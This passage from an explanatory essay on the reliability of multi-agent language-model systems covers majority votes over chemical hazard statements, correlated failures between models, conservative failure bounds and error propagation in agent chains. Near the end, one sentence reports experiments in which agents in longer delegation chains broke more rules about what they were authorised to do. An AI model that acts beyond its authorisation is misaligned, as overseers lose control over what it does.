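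where $a$ is the best agent's failure rate. With the failure rates observed for Gemini and Qwen, the right-hand side is 7.8%. Adding these two models therefore helps only if GPT-5-mini fails on more than 7.8% of the chemicals with several statements, and it didn't fail once in 70 runs. The researchers sensibly recommend comparing a vote with the best single agent, not with the average one.

### When the vote itself fails

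The calculation in the table assumes that the combining rule fails once in a thousand demands. If the rule fails on 5% of demands, the range for the vote rises to between 0.083 and 0.108. Its lower end is then slightly above Gemini's alone, so most of the benefit over the middle model is gone. Improving the agents or adding more of them can't bring the failure probability below 5%, because even three perfect agents would depend on the same faulty rule.

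The combining rule caused the only wrong vote in the study. The rule kept every hazard statement that at least two models reported. When a server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone, the two remaining models had to agree, but one of them had left out a statement, so the vote dropped it. The calculation doesn't include this fallback for a missing answer.

One possible safeguard is to send disagreements to a human reviewer. The reviewer then becomes another component with their own failure probability, which the study did not test.

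### What nine chemicals can show

The calculated range overlaps the range fitted to the observed votes, so the calculation is roughly consistent with the votes. Both ranges come from the same runs, so the overlap doesn't show that the method can predict results for new chemicals.

The fitted range is lower mainly because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, whereas about three joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers' formula also counts any two wrong answers as a failed vote, which is usually too pessimistic. If one model omits one hazard statement and another omits a different one, both statements still get two votes. This explains little of the difference here, because when they failed, Gemini returned no statements and Qwen always omitted one, so a joint failure would have lost the vote anyway.

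That absence is also weak evidence. Gemini's failures were all on one chemical and Qwen's were on three others. If the chemicals on which they failed were chosen at random from the seven with several statements, there would be a 4/7 chance of no overlap. When the researchers repeated the analysis with each chemical counted once, the ranges became 0.004 to 0.335 for GPT-5-mini and 0.048 to 0.407 for the calculated vote. These ranges overlap too much to tell from nine chemicals whether the vote is better or worse than the best model.

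Uncertainty about the weights made less difference. When the researchers let the share of single-statement chemicals vary from 5% to 35%, the width of the vote's range grew from 0.0264 to 0.0382. They conclude that more evidence about the agents would help more than better usage data, at least when the weights stay within that interval. An assessor who knew nothing about the weights would get a range of 0.001 to 0.069, and that lack of knowledge would account for most of its width.

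The shared-cause calculation probably understates the risk of models failing together. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 moves the upper end of the vote's range only from 0.062 to 0.072, because the shared part can't exceed the failure probability of the best model. But the two weaker models may share weaknesses that the best one lacks. If Qwen failed on every chemical that Gemini fails on, the vote would fail on at least 10% of chemicals with several statements, and $Q$ would be at least 0.08.

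### How often models fail together

A much larger experiment suggests that shared failures are common. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of agents 18,000 simulated tasks from shops and banks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. A program scored the answers, so no model judge could introduce shared errors. The first agent always ran on the same small model from Mistral, and the researchers changed the second:

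| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| A smaller Mistral model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| A Google model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When two agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent made its failures less dependent on the first agent's, but the Google model still failed 87% of the time when the first agent failed. Choosing that different model from another vendor brought no consistent additional benefit.

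In this arrangement the first agent passed its work to the second, so some joint failures could have come from the first agent's errors spreading to the second. Spreading errors can't explain all of the joint failures, because copies of the same model that never saw each other's answers still both failed about 84% of the tasks that either failed.

These figures pool six kinds of task. If the models nearly always failed at some kinds and nearly always succeeded at others, their failures would overlap heavily even if they were independent within each kind. Calculating the overlap separately for each kind would show how much of it comes from some kinds being harder for all the models, and how much remains within each kind.

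### Claims that don't assume independence

If nobody knows how failures overlap, an assessor can calculate the worst case. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, did this for components that have passed all their tests. They look for the least-tested group of components whose joint failure would make the system fail. If $N_{\min}$ is the total number of tests on that group, then

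$$Q \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}$$

Suppose three different programs each pass 1,000 tests and the system takes a majority vote. The system can fail if any two of them fail, so $N_{\min}$ is 2,000 and the 95% bound is 0.0015. Passing 3,000 tests of the whole system would give a bound of 0.0010. If the three programs instead work in a chain in which each must succeed, $N_{\min}$ is 1,000 and the bound is 0.0030. The component tests must be independent and have the same mix of tasks as real use.

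For agents that sometimes fail, Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often small groups of agents succeed on the same demands, then find the lowest system reliability that fits those records. In one experiment, four agents all succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. Results for single agents and pairs supported a lower limit of only 25% on the chance that all four succeed. Adding results for groups of three raised it to 41%. An ordinary confidence bound from the observed joint successes of all four would be about 50%, so it is worth testing the whole group directly when possible. These limits apply only to the tested mix of demands, models and arrangement.

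### When one agent changes the next one's demands

In a chain, the second agent receives the first agent's output rather than the customers' original demands, so it has its own operational profile.

Suppose one agent summarises each customer's complaint and another answers on the basis of the summary. The answering agent fails on 2% of clear summaries and 30% of garbled ones. The summarising agent garbles 2% of charge questions and 25% of refund disputes. If $T_{jk}$ is the probability that a demand from subdomain $j$ reaches the second agent in class $k$, the weights at the second stage are

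$$p'_k = \sum_j p_j\, T_{jk}$$

At the phone company, where 5% of conversations are refund disputes, 3.2% of summaries are garbled and the answering agent fails on 2.9% of demands. At the travel agency, where 70% of conversations are refund disputes, 18% of summaries are garbled and the agent fails on 7.1% of demands. A developer who tested the agent only on clear summaries would report a 2% failure rate to both companies.

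An update to one agent can therefore make another agent's results out of date. If a new version of the summarising agent garbles 10% of charge questions, the answering agent's failure rate at the phone company rises to 5.0%, even though the answering agent hasn't changed.

This calculation assumes that a garbled summary is equally harmful for both kinds of question. If it isn't, the assessor has to keep track of where each summary came from:

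$$Q = \sum_j p_j \sum_k T_{jk}\, r_{jk}$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the probability that the final answer fails when a demand from subdomain $j$ reaches the second agent in class $k$. The assessor again combines the stages within each original subdomain before applying the weights. *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, by Hamlet, Mason and Woit, proposed a similar division of work for conventional software. Developers measure their components, and a system designer later calculates the reliability of the whole system.

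The oracle has to judge the final answer against what the customer originally asked. If the first agent writes a clear summary of the wrong complaint, the second may answer it perfectly and still give the customer the wrong advice. Rabanser and colleagues point out that later agents can accept something one agent made up as a premise. Adding copies of the last agent doesn't help, because every copy receives the same mistake. In the chemical study, if a first agent opened the wrong page for 3% of chemicals, all three models would read the wrong page for those chemicals. The published ranges don't include this kind of error because the researchers supplied the correct pages.

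Other researchers began to study such chains in 2026. *More Agents, More Reliable?* describes two papers, by Custers and Aslansefat and by Donaldson and colleagues, in which estimates of confidence pass from stage to stage through a network of probabilities. Both use a benchmark in place of an operational profile and assume that the combining rule never fails. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues in which agents in some longer chains of delegation completed more tasks but also broke more rules about what they were authorised to do.

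For the two-agent chatbot, the most useful tests of the answering agent would use a random sample of summaries that the current summarising agent wrote from real customers' conversations. The developer should keep the original conversation with each summary and take a new sample whenever the summarising agent changes.
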